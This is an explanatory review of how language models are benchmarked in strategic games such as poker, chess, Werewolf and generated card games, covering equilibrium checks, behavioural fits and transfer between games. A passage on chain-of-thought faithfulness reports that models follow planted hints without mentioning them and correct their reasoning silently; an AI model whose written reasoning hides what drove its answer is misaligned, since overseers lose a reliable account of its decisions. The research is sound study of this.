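Even for a small game, the standard is only as good as the calculation behind it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had derived their original 34% bluffing target for Strategic Claim from payoffs that differed from those in their software. In the game that the models actually played, challenging a bluff earns 4 points and challenging an honest claim loses 2. If a claim is a bluff with probability p, a challenge is worth

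4p − 2(1 − p)

which is zero when p is ⅓. The corrected equilibrium produces exactly this proportion. A player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else tells the truth. A claim of 6 then comes from an honest 6 with probability 1/6 and from a bluffing 1 with probability 1/12, so a third of such claims are bluffs. The same is true of claims of 3, 4 and 5.

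The old target of 34% was for players with a 1, 2 or 3, but their bluff rate at this equilibrium is ⅔, about twice as high. The rate over all six numbers is ⅓, which is a different measure but so close to 34% that the original error was harder to spot.

Checking exploitability would have caught the error. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested the old strategy against the real payoffs, a best response gained about 1.05 points per round, in a game where each player earns 1.375 points per round at equilibrium. For the corrected strategy, the gain is zero to within the computer's precision. Designers can run this check on any game small enough to solve, as long as they use the payoffs in the software rather than those in the written description. The check confirms that a strategy is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. Pechon-Elkins and Chun don't claim that theirs is unique, so a model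 that bluffs at a different rate hasn't necessarily played badly.

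## Can a benchmark measure how a model reasons?

A regret score measures how much worse a move was than the best available one, but it doesn't explain why the model made it. A model that folds a strong hand may have misread its cards, overestimated its opponent's, or chosen almost at random. Anyone who wants to predict its play in new situations needs to know which of these happened. Researchers have therefore asked models factual questions before each move, fitted formulas to their choices, and read the reasoning they write down.

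### Questions with computed answers

Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *GAMEBoT*, split each decision into two or three smaller problems that a program can solve exactly. One of their eight games is Surround, in which two players each steer a growing line and try not to hit a wall or either line. Before choosing a direction, the model has to answer three questions:

1. What is in each of the four neighbouring cells?
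2. Which moves are possible?
3. Do those moves lead to a safe path of at least ten empty cells?

The model writes its answers in a fixed format, and the program compares them with the correct ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 99% of the time on each of the first two questions, but scored only 0.22 out of 1 on the third. That figure is an F1 score, which suits questions where one answer is much more common than the other:

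F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

If a player can win immediately in only one position out of ten, a model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time, but its F1 score is zero because it identifies none of the immediate wins.

Claude could evidently read the cells around it but not plan a route through them, which a win rate wouldn't have shown. The combined score is less informative because it depends on how the evaluator weights the questions. Claude's published score for Surround is 0.61, which matches an average that gives the third question half the total weight. With equal weights, the score would be 0.73.

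Lin and colleagues tested 17 models, mostly from 2024, with 20 matches per pair in each game. GPT-4o had the best average score on the intermediate questions, at 0.52. Models that answered these questions well also tended to win, with a correlation of about 0.92 between the two sets of published averages. The questions therefore add little to the game results for ranking models, but are more useful for explaining exceptions to this pattern.

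In the table-tennis game Pong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score on the questions (0.97) but only a modest result in the game. Recordings showed that it correctly predicted where the ball would arrive and tried to centre its paddle exactly there. Because the game skips frames, the paddle jumped back and forth around the right spot and sometimes missed the ball. In Texas hold'em, Gemini-Pro scored 0.10 on the questions and still had the third-best result in the game.

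A low score on the questions doesn't always mean poor analysis. In a later test on Connect Four, DeepSeek-R1 beat Gemini 2.0 Pro by seven games to three and tied 8–8 with o1-preview, but it scored 0.18 on the questions, compared with 0.85 for o1-preview. Lin and colleagues found that R1 often failed to report its intermediate answers as instructed, so its score partly measures formatting, much as a chess score does when illegal replies lose games.

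Asking the questions can also change how a model plays. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o play tic-tac-toe against itself, giving one side their full prompt and the other a general instruction to think step by step. The side with the full prompt won 14 games and lost five. That prompt contained strategic advice as well as the questions, so we can't tell which helped. Lin and colleagues loosened the prompt for reasoning models because a strict sequence of steps seemed to hold them back. The method therefore tests how well a model follows one recommended way of thinking, and a strong player may think differently.

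### Fitting a formula to choices

A behavioural model needs no written reasoning, because it works from the choices alone. The best known is quantal response, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed into a theory of equilibrium in 1995. It assumes that players choose better actions more often, but not always. In its logit form,

P(action) = e^(λ × expected payoff of that action) ÷ sum of e^(λ × expected payoff) over all actions

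Here λ is the player's sensitivity to payoffs. When λ is zero, every action is equally likely, and as λ grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the best one. If one of two actions is worth a chip more than the other, a player chooses the better action 73% of the time when λ is 1 and 95% of the time when λ is 3. In a quantal response equilibrium, all players choose this way and correctly anticipate each other's probabilities.

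Real players may not anticipate each other this well, so some theories assign them levels of reasoning. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and a level-2 player responds to a mixture of levels 0 and 1. In the river game, a level-1 fugitive expects the hunter to pick a bridge at random, so he prefers the safe one. A level-1 hunter, expecting a random fugitive, also prefers the safe bridge. A level-2 fugitive might think that half of all hunters are level 0 and half are level 1. He would then expect to meet the hunter at the safe bridge about three times out of four, so he would take the rocky one.

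Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, combined the two ideas in a model called truncated quantal response equilibrium. It has two parameters:

share of choices made at level k = τ^k × e^(−τ) ÷ k!

sensitivity at level k = γ × k

The average level of reasoning is τ, and γ adjusts for how strongly the particular game's payoffs affect choices. When τ is 1, about 37% of choices come from level 0, 37% from level 1 and 18% from level 2. A program searches for the values of τ and γ that make a model's choices most likely.

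Jia and colleagues tested 22 models on 13 single-decision games, 30 times each. Counting ties, o3-mini had the highest τ in seven games, DeepSeek-R1 in five and o1 in four. Larger models didn't always do better. Asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to help models with a low τ, but the effect was erratic. In the basic competitive game, it raised Claude 3 Opus's τ from 1.1 to 4.3 and lowered GPT-4o's from 1.5 to 0.5. Telling a model to take on a demographic identity could also change its τ. GPT-4o's was higher when it was told to be a woman than when it was told to be a man.

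A model's τ also varied enormously from game to game:

| τ in the basic version of each game | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Granite 3.1 MoE (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competitive** | 4.74 | 0.08 | 1.10 |
| **Cooperative** | 2.80 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| **Mixed motives** | 0.14 | 2.72 | 3.90 |

R1 ranks last of the 22 models in one game and near the top in the next, and it is hard to believe that its depth of reasoning changes that much. The last row is stranger still, since a model with three billion parameters comes first and o1 comes last. The mixed-motive games are like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A player can see this without predicting its opponent's move, so every level of reasoning above zero favours defection. In such a game, τ mostly reflects how often a model defected. A model with a low τ often cooperated, perhaps because it gave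 weight to the other player's payoff.

Jia and colleagues fitted τ and γ separately for each game. In a symmetric game with two actions, 30 trials give only one proportion, which many combinations of τ and γ can produce. Without a further assumption, the fit can't distinguish a deep reasoner who is rather insensitive to payoffs from a shallow one who is very sensitive to them.

### A fixed bluffing rate predicts as well

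Pechon-Elkins and Chun used quantal response in their own study but objected to it when they audited the results. One of their objections is that λ multiplies payoffs, so its value depends on their units. A player with a λ of 1 when payoffs are in dollars has a λ of 0.01 for the same behaviour when they are in cents. Evaluators therefore can't compare values of λ from games with different payoffs without rescaling them. In the version that Jia and colleagues used, a change of units alters γ and leaves τ the same, as long as the fit can separate the two.

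Temperature causes a similar problem. A language model picks each piece of text with a probability proportional to

e^(the model's score for that text ÷ temperature)

which has the same form as the quantal response formula. If the scores rose in proportion to payoffs, halving the temperature would double λ without any change in what the model preferred. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried to measure this by running Claude Haiku at four temperatures. Its bluff rate was 57%, 65%, 50% and 55% as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1, but with ten games at each setting, these differences could easily be chance.

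The formula also gives misleading results when a model's moves serve a goal other than its own payoff. GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 99.5% of its moves in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, yet its estimated λ was zero, the value for a player who tosses a coin. The payoffs in the formula mostly favoured defection and λ can't be negative, so zero was the closest possible fit.

The most direct test was whether λ helps to predict choices. Pechon-Elkins and Chun went back to Strategic Claim, their bluffing game, and looked at decisions by players whose secret number was 1, 2 or 3. They fitted each candidate to 70% of the games and used it to predict bluffs in the other 30%, repeating this with five different splits. The simplest candidate was a fixed bluffing rate for each model, with no strategy in it. The scores below are the average logarithm of the probability each candidate gave to the choices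 players made. Values closer to zero are better, and a coin toss scores −0.693.

| | Actual bluff rate | Fixed rate for each model | Two-thirds for every model | Quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 73% | −0.620 | −0.615 | −0.693 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 71% | −0.608 | −0.611 | −0.680 |
| **DeepSeek V3** | 63% | −0.650 | −0.644 | −0.691 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 29% | −0.605 | −0.899 | −0.693 |
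| **GPT-4o-mini** | 11% | −0.363 | −1.020 | −0.693 |

Quantal response was barely better than a coin toss for any model. The two-thirds rate, which is how often players with a 1, 2 or 3 bluff at this game's equilibrium, did well only for models that happened to bluff about that often with those numbers. The detailed equilibrium strategy, which bluffs with every 1 and 2 but never with a 3, failed for all five models. Claude Haiku did nearly the reverse, bluffing with 50% of its 1s, 82% of its 2s and 88% of its 3s.

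This isn't a fair test of quantal response in general, because the expected payoffs in the λ calculations came from an earlier description of the game that didn't match the software, and they relied on fixed guesses about how often the opponent would challenge. With the right payoffs, the formula might predict better. But the fixed rate is a sensible minimum standard, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun criticise Jia and colleagues for not applying it. If a measure of strategic depth can't predict a model's choices better than the model's own habits do, there is little reason to interpret it as depth. In simulations, the method recovered λ accurately when players followed the formula, so larger samples wouldn't have solved the problem.

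### Scoring the written reasoning

Evaluators can also read what a model writes before it moves. In the card game where the holder of the queen has to decide whether to call a bet, DeepSeek V3.1 called every time. According to Shadarevian and colleagues, its reasoning treated the jack and the king as equally likely and concluded that calling was profitable, but the other models almost always had the king when they bet. The written reasoning suggests that DeepSeek lost chips because it had a mistaken belief about its opponents, which the chip total alone would not show.

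To do this on a large scale, Shadarevian and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, score the reasoning behind 9,778 moves. It gave each text 0 to 3 points on three scales, without judging whether the move was good:

| | 0 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | doesn't use its own hand as evidence | combines several private sources and calculates with them |
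| **Planning** | considers only the present move | works through two or more conditional futures |
| **Opponent modelling** | ignores the opponent | considers what the opponent expects it to do |

The researchers then tested whether each type of reasoning went with larger winnings in the games that seemed to require it. The increase in winnings associated with each extra point for private information was 1.15 chips larger in the third of games where it mattered most than in the other games. For planning, the increase was 0.93 chips larger in the games where a good move depends most on what happens later. Opponent modelling showed no such pattern. When the researchers compared only the top and bottom thirds of the games, the differences were 0.59 chips for private information, 0.69 for planning and 0.08 for opponent modelling, with standard errors of about 0.2.

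Four judges from three companies scored the same 869 texts, and the pattern was the same under each of them. The results depend more on the choice of games. Neither of the positive results was statistically significant with the six measures of difficulty that Shadarevian and colleagues had used to select their games.

The researchers also stress that the results are associations. A model may write more about its hand when the hand is likely to decide the game, and such hands may simply win more chips. The size of the effect is a reason to suspect this, because 1.15 chips is more than the gap between the first and ninth models in the main ranking. The researchers also compared each move's text with the result of the whole deal, which includes luck and every later move. Using the regret of the move itself, at least in the games they solved, would remove much of this noise.

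The result for opponent modelling is weak evidence about whether such reasoning is useful in general, because single deals gave the models almost nothing to base a prediction on. The same scale might produce a very different result in a hundred-hand poker match.

### Does the text show what caused the move?

Even a perfect judge of the text can only assess what the model wrote. Some providers hide a model's reasoning, so the visible text may be a summary or a justification that the model wrote after deciding. Reasoning can also mislead when it is shown in full. In the standard test of this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. Models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

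Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step directly. They cut a model's reasoning off after each step, had the model continue from that point 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step matters if adding it sharply changes that count. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two steps raising the possibility of an error, which look almost equally important on the page. The first made no difference. In the second, the model found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and its chance of reaching the final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

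Language models acting as judges identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but far less well than the precision of the measurements would allow. Training a judge for the task helped a lot with wrong answers and much less with right ones. In many cases, little of the text mattered. In 61% of the responses that the small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its thinking mode on, it was likely to reach the right answer from the first step to the last.

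These were mathematics problems and small models, so the figures may not apply to leading models playing poker. Written reasoning may also be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. Du and colleagues cite research suggesting this, and in their own tests nearly every response to the hardest problems contained a step that mattered. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, though the study used only one kind of hint on one set of questions. But *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) cites findings that models correct errors in their reasoning without saying so, or ignore the reasoning when they answer. A written plan is therefore useful evidence of how a model chose a difficult move, but weak evidence when the move is routine.

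Researchers could apply the same test to games. They could cut off a poker-playing model's reasoning just after it predicts that the opponent is bluffing, then compare how often the model calls with and without that prediction. If the rate hardly changes, the prediction probably didn't cause the call. Testing every step would take a lot of compute, because each step needs dozens of continuations, but evaluators could run the test on a sample of important decisions.

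### Statistics of play

Counting what a model does avoids the question of whether its words are sincere. For their poker tournament, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report how often each model voluntarily put money into the pot, along with how often it raised, called and folded in common situations:

| | Hands played voluntarily | BB/100 |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 96% | +47 |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 90% | −95 |
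| **o3** | 89% | +30 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 87% | +13 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 55% | −15 |

Among nine of the ten models, those that played more hands generally won more, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Including the tenth, GPT-5 mini, lowers the correlation to 0.54, because it played almost as many hands as the winner and lost far more than any other model. The number of hands a model plays describes its style well and helped to explain why GPT-5 mini could beat a cautious opponent like Gemini 3 Pro, but it doesn't show whether the model chose the right hands to play.

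In Werewolf, the obvious statistics could penalise good play. An evaluator might count how often the seer survives, but a seer who exposes a werewolf and dies the next night may have won the game for the village. Game Arena prompts models to put the team's victory above their own survival, so a survival rate would penalise a model for following instructions. Votes are also ambiguous. A werewolf who votes to expel its partner may be making a mistake, or it may be trying to look innocent by voting against a partner who would be expelled anyway.

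A measure of reasoning needs validating as much as a win rate does. In the first version of their study, Pechon-Elkins and Chun reported a λ of 1.10 for Kimi K2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the corrected estimates for all the other models are close to zero. Most of the moves behind the 1.10 were defections that the parser had entered for empty replies, so the estimate was not good evidence that Kimi K2 was unusually responsive to its payoffs.

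## Does strength in one game carry over to another?

Most people who look at a language model's score in a game such as Kuhn poker want to know how the model would handle a negotiation, an auction or a price war. The score helps predict this only if strength in one game carries over to others. It might not carry over, because the model may have memorised good play in a famous game, so that its score partly measures its training data. The model may also have a real but narrow skill, such as looking several moves ahead on a board where nothing is hidden.

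Researchers disguise familiar games or invent new ones to test whether models are relying on memorised play. They also compare how the same models rank across many games to test whether their skill is narrow.

### First in chess, eighth in poker

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found a clear ranking within each of Game Arena's first three games, but the rankings differed from game to game. These are the positions of seven models in early 2026:

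| | Chess (11 models) | Werewolf (8 models) | Poker (10 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| **o3** | 3 | – | 2 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **Grok 4** | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Gemini 3 Pro led in chess and Werewolf but lost 15 big blinds per 100 hands in poker. For the ten models that played both chess and poker, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.16. Ten models are too few for a reliable figure, and leaving out Gemini 3 Pro alone raises the correlation to 0.42.

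Excessive caution probably caused much of Gemini 3 Pro's loss in poker. When it had the first decision in a hand, it raised 53% of the time, while six of the ten models raised more than 85% of the time. It also folded to opponents' opening raises more often than any other model. Because every hand has forced bets, folding this often loses chips. This habit could have put Gemini 3 Pro in eighth place even if it reasons well about hidden cards.

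Later ratings from Plomecka and colleagues show a similar pattern. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranks 6th of 39 models in chess but last of 28 in poker, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks 7th in chess but 27th in poker. Gemini 3.7 Flash ranks 5th in poker, however, so not all of Google's models are weak at it. Across the 28 models that have played both games, the correlation between the two is 0.34. It rises to 0.58 without Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, although removing the worst-fitting models always makes a correlation look stronger.

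Strength doesn't carry over reliably even between games that seem closely related. Chess and checkers are both board games with no hidden information, and performance in the two has a correlation of 0.57 across the same 28 models. Yet Claude Opus 5 ranks 26th of 39 in chess and 6th in checkers.

### Varied openings and disguised tic-tac-toe

Chess results may reflect memorised play, because the internet is full of recorded games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a second tournament with set openings and got almost the same ranking, so the original ranking didn't depend on the Sicilian Defence. But this doesn't rule out memorisation, because each opening was only one move by each side, and the models have probably seen thousands of games that begin with each one.

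The engine Stockfish's evaluations are better evidence that memorised openings don't explain the difference between the models. The models were roughly level in the opening, and the difference emerged in the middle of the game, where they are much less likely to have seen the exact position before.

Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tried to separate memory from reasoning more directly. Their test software, PlyBench, disguises a game without changing its structure. In one disguise of tic-tac-toe, two players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. The numbers can be arranged in a grid, with 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom, so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. No other three numbers do, so claiming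 a number is the same as marking a square in tic-tac-toe. A harder version adds 5 to every number, which makes the winning total 30. Another version presents the original number game as a story about crossing a river in three jumps.

Six small and mid-range models each played 100 games of every version against a perfect opponent. The figures below are the share of their moves that were optimal, leaving out positions where every move was equally good:

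| | Plain tic-tac-toe | Numbers 6 to 14 |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite** | 95.6% | 99.1% |
| **Qwen 3.5 122B** | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 92.2% | 97.1% |
| **GPT-OSS 120B** | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| **GPT-5 nano** | 88.0% | 78.5% |

Four of the models played the disguised game at least as well as the original. Rada and Lisý conclude that the disguises left performance largely unchanged, but this understates the effect on the other two, whose error rates roughly doubled. Those two may have relied on the familiar form of the game, or the arithmetic may just have been harder for them in the disguised version.

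The disguises also worked less well than intended. In the version that used the numbers 1 to 9, three of the models named tic-tac-toe in more than 90% of the summaries of their reasoning. A model that recognises the game can translate the position and use what it remembers, so Rada and Lisý say that their test doesn't cleanly separate recall from reasoning. Their best evidence for reasoning comes from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its summaries of the harder version but still chose an optimal move 99.1% of the time. It may sometimes have recognised the game without naming it.

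The strongest models in the study played plain tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, so Rada and Lisý tested them on Connect Four instead. Victor Allis showed in 1988 how the first player can always win that game. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each played ten games against a search program that sometimes makes mistakes, moving first in half of them. They lost all thirty, after about ten of their own moves on average. A model that had memorised the winning strategy would have won at least the five games in which it moved first. Ten games per model leave a wide margin of error, but these models evidently couldn't use a solution that people had written about for decades.

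### Writing new games

Testing models on a game that is really new avoids the problem of recognition. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent games, describe them in words and program them. They trained an opponent for each game by having it play against itself. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7% to 9% of their games against these opponents, while the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 won 31% to 36%.

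This benchmark, gg-bench, can produce any number of games, and every model faces the same trained opponents. But the language model that invents the games may borrow heavily from games in its training data. The trained opponents also probably play some games better than others, so a high win rate may just reflect a poorly trained opponent.

To get more control over the rules, Shadarevian and colleagues built GENSTRAT, a system that assembles two-player card games from ready-made parts: a deck, private hands, rounds of betting, auctions, chances to look at a card, and conditions that decide which round comes next. A number called a seed fixes every random choice, so anyone with the same seed and settings can rebuild the same game. Each part comes with its own written explanation, and the program joins these into a rulebook for the models. One setting controls how often complicated features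 appear, so the researchers can make harder games as models improve.

Many random combinations make bad games, so the program plays each one 2,000 times with random moves. It rejects a game if players average more than ten moves each, if one seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner, or if too many rules hardly ever matter. Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed. The researchers then chose 50 for the benchmark one at a time, each as different as possible from those already chosen.

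Seed 4643 is one of the harder games. The eight-card deck has a 10, jack, queen and king in each of two suits. Each player starts with ten chips, puts three into the pot and receives three cards. Some hands secretly let a player look at one of the opponent's cards. In the first round of betting, a player can bet any amount. Before the second round, each player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip, and then both draw another card. Further rounds may follow, including one where both players secretly choose "Press", "Hold" or "Bluff". The higher total wins, with a three-point penalty for each king and a three-point bonus for a pair of jacks.

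Poker habits are a poor guide in this game. A king is worth 13 − 3 = 10 points, no more than a ten, and two jacks (25 points) beat two queens (24). The draw uses up the last two cards in the deck, so each player can then work out the opponent's whole hand by elimination. Paying to look at a card just before the draw is therefore a waste, but a player will notice this only by reading ahead in the rules.

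### Five kinds of difficulty

Shadarevian and colleagues describe each game on five scales, which they call complexity axes. They calculate all five by simulating simple players, without using any results from language models:

| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| **State space** | how many different situations players meet in 3,000 random deals |
| **Temporal contingency** | how much the best action depends on hidden cards and on what happens later |
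| **Opponent dependence** | how much the comparison between actions changes with the opponent |
| **Private information** | how much a player loses by ignoring its own cards when it plans |
| **Precision** | how much a small departure from the best action costs |

The second axis matters most in the results. Suppose folding always loses one chip, while calling wins two chips in one possible future and loses two in another, and both futures are equally likely. The four payoffs have a variance of 2.25. Of this, 0.25 comes from calling being better on average, and 1 comes from the first future being kinder to the player overall. The remaining 1 comes from calling being right in one future and wrong in the other. Temporal contingency is that last part's share of the total:

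1 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 0.44

A game can score high without requiring any planning, despite what the name suggests. The researchers give the example of a player betting on a coin that has already landed out of sight. There is nothing to plan, but the game gets the highest possible score because the best bet depends entirely on something unknown.

### Twelve models and fifty games

Twelve models played 40,412 matches, two for each deal with the seats swapped, and the researchers fitted one strength per model to the chip margins. Nine models played in April and May 2026. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1, joined in September and met only three to five opponents each, so their margins of error are wider. The last two columns show later tests on games outside the benchmark:

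| Chips per deal | 50 games | 95% interval | Ten fresh games | Ten games without betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 | +0.82 | +1.69 |
| **GPT-5.4** | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 | +0.73 | +0.44 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 | – | – |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 | +0.65 | +0.48 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 | +0.52 | −0.14 |
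| **Claude Fable 5.1** | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 | +0.69 | +0.65 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 | – | – |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | +0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| **DeepSeek V3.1** | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 | −0.33 | +0.06 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 | −0.52 | −0.72 |
| **Qwen 3.5** | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 | −0.61 | −1.23 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 | −1.76 | −1.18 |

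The ranking depends little on any one game. When Shadarevian and colleagues left out each game in turn, the average Kendall correlation with the full ranking was 0.956, which means that only one or two of the 66 pairs of models changed order on average. In the worst case, about four pairs did. Rankings based on far fewer games were usually similar too. With five random games, the median Spearman correlation with the full ranking was 0.89, but in one in twenty draws it was 0.68 or lower. With 25 games, the median rose to 0.97 and the one-in-twenty figure to 0.87.

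Harder games separate the models more. The gap between first and last is 3.3 chips over all fifty games and 5.6 over the eight hardest, which is 1.7 times as wide. Part of this increase comes from the higher stakes in the hardest games. After the researchers adjusted for stakes, the gap was 1.35 times as wide. Even in the hardest games, the margins of error of the top six models overlap.

### Predicting new games

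Shadarevian and colleagues tested directly whether strength carries over to new games. They drew ten new games from the generator and, before the first match, predicted each model's strength in them from the original fifty games. The predicted and actual strengths had a Spearman correlation of 0.96. The correlation was 0.83 for ten card games without betting, in which players draft cards and try to collect sets.

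The researchers then built six games of other kinds. Three were card games about secret objectives, drafting, and bluffing over when to end the game. The others were a board game with hidden pieces, a market in which two firms compete repeatedly, and a contract negotiation. Results in single games correlated with the original ranking at 0.66 to 0.88. When the researchers averaged each model's results over all six games, the correlation was 0.95.

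Such high correlations are less surprising given the wide range of the ten models tested, from GPT-6 Astra to Llama 3.3. A forecaster who knew only which five models belonged in the top half, and ordered each half at random, would still achieve an average correlation of 0.76 with the true ranking. Most of the single-game results are only a little better than that. The averages of 0.95 and 0.96 are clearly better, so the original ranking contains finer information than which half each model belongs in.

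The results could also reflect general ability instead of strategic skill. To check, the researchers used LMArena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes on their answers. LMArena's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the results in the six new games. Its correlation with the benchmark's ranking of the same ten models was also 0.72. The partial correlation, which removes the part that both rankings share with LMArena, is

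(0.95 − 0.72 × 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72²) ≈ 0.90

So the card games predict results in the new games well even after accounting for LMArena, though with ten models the 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. For example, LMArena voters ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra fifth of the ten, but Astra was the stronger player in both the old and the new games.

This is a useful check, but LMArena is a weak control because people's votes only loosely measure reasoning ability. A ranking based on hard logic or planning problems with no opponent might account for much more of the link between the games.

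Memorised poker strategy probably explains very little of the strongest models' lead. Their lead grew with distance from Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, whereas memorisation should have made it largest in the games closest to those two. Once the researchers allowed for the five axes, distance made almost no difference.

### What the average hides

Although the overall ranking is stable, a model's strength still varies a lot from game to game. Llama was so much weaker than the rest that it makes this variation look small beside the differences in overall strength. When Shadarevian and colleagues left it out and corrected for luck, the game-to-game variation was 0.65 times as large as the variation in overall strength. From this ratio we can estimate how closely the models' true strengths in one of these games match their strengths in another:

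1 ÷ (1 + 0.65) ≈ 0.61

The margin of error on the ratio is wide, so this correlation could be from about 0.4 to 0.9. It may also understate the agreement, because higher stakes in one game widen the gaps between models without changing their order. For averages over ten games, the same calculation gives 1 ÷ (1 + 0.065) ≈ 0.94, close to what the researchers found with their ten fresh games. Averaging over more games reduces the effect of a model's particular strengths and weaknesses, much as averaging over more deals reduces the effect of luck.

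A company that plans to use a model in one specific setting can't rely on this averaging. Claude Fable 5.1 came first of ten in the new board game and third in the market, but sixth to eighth in the three new card games. The five axes don't make such results easy to predict either. They explain only about a third of the variation between games even for GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, and almost none for several other models.

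The negotiation also measured separately how much a model earned for itself and how much value the two sides created together, which a single score would combine. Models that ranked higher in the card games tended to earn more for themselves (a correlation of 0.82), but the correlation with the value created together was only 0.54. Skill at betting games therefore seems to predict who gets the larger share better than it predicts who finds a good deal for both sides.

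Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most striking exception, was among the four best models in the generated betting games but ranks 27th of 28 in Game Arena's poker. It can evidently bet well with hidden cards, so something about hold'em or the way Game Arena runs it must cause the low rank. Much poker advice assumes a table of six or more players, where folding most hands is right. If Gemini learned to fold that often from its training data, memorised strategy lowered its score. Other differences between the games, such as the hundred-hand episodes and larger bets in Game Arena, could matter too.

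### Skill profiles

Plomecka and colleagues try to describe such differences with a profile of six skills for each model: planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning about uncertainty, social reasoning and language. Fifteen AI researchers rated from 0 to 5 how much each of the ten games on the Unified Leaderboard requires each skill. They skipped games they didn't know, so some games had only three raters. The raters agreed fairly well, at 0.745 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

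A model's score for a skill is the average, over the games it has played, of

how much the game requires the skill × (the model's expected win rate − ½)

Suppose that chess is rated 5 for planning and 1 for uncertainty, while poker is rated 3 and 5. A model expected to win 70% of its chess games and 40% of its poker matches then gets (5 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.35 for planning and (1 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.1) ÷ 2 = −0.15 for uncertainty. Finally, a program rescales the scores for each skill so that the weakest model gets 0 and the strongest gets 1.

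The profiles can distinguish models with nearly the same overall rating. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were four Elo points apart when the leaderboard had 23 models. Opus scored higher on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, and won their pairing in every board game with open information except chess. Sol scored higher on the other three skills and won their poker pairing by 118 matches to 82. Opus wrote 1.7 to 2.9 times as much reasoning per turn in the board games it won, so some of the difference may come from effort rather than skill.

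However, the profiles contain no new evidence about the models. They only combine the game results with people's opinions of which skills each game requires, so a model that wins at chess gets credit for planning whether or not it planned. They can also hide a serious weakness. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, scores at or near the top in all six skills even though it came last in Dots and Boxes. It is safer to use the separate results for each game, although they are less tidy.

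### One ability or several?

The best evidence for a general ability is that results in generated card games predicted results in a board game, a market and a negotiation. The models' individual decisions also suggest one. When Shadarevian and colleagues compared replies to identical prompts, models of similar strength agreed more often than other pairs, while models from the same company agreed no more often than the rest. A statistical search of the results found only one pattern clearly stronger than chance, which was that strong models gained more and weak ones lost more in some games, mostly those with high temporal contingency. Fifty games may be too few to reveal subtler specialities.

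The case that strategic reasoning is several abilities rather than one rests on famous games. The leading models rank quite differently in chess, checkers and poker, and the gaps are far too large to be luck. But the differences may reflect what each model has read or practised more than separate kinds of strategic talent, because models have had the most opportunity to pick up habits and knowledge of famous games from training data, and no such opportunity with new games.

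The two sets of results are compatible. A broad ability seems to separate strong models from weak ones in unfamiliar two-player games, while experience and habits specific to a game have a large effect on the order among the leaders. It is less clear that this ability is strategic, because the gap between the strongest and weakest models in the card games was smaller where more depended on the opponent. More than half of the weakest models' losses to the top six came from deals where they held weak hands, and the single mistake that lost them the most was calling a bet with a weak hand, which a player can avoid with a basic sense of what its cards are worth.

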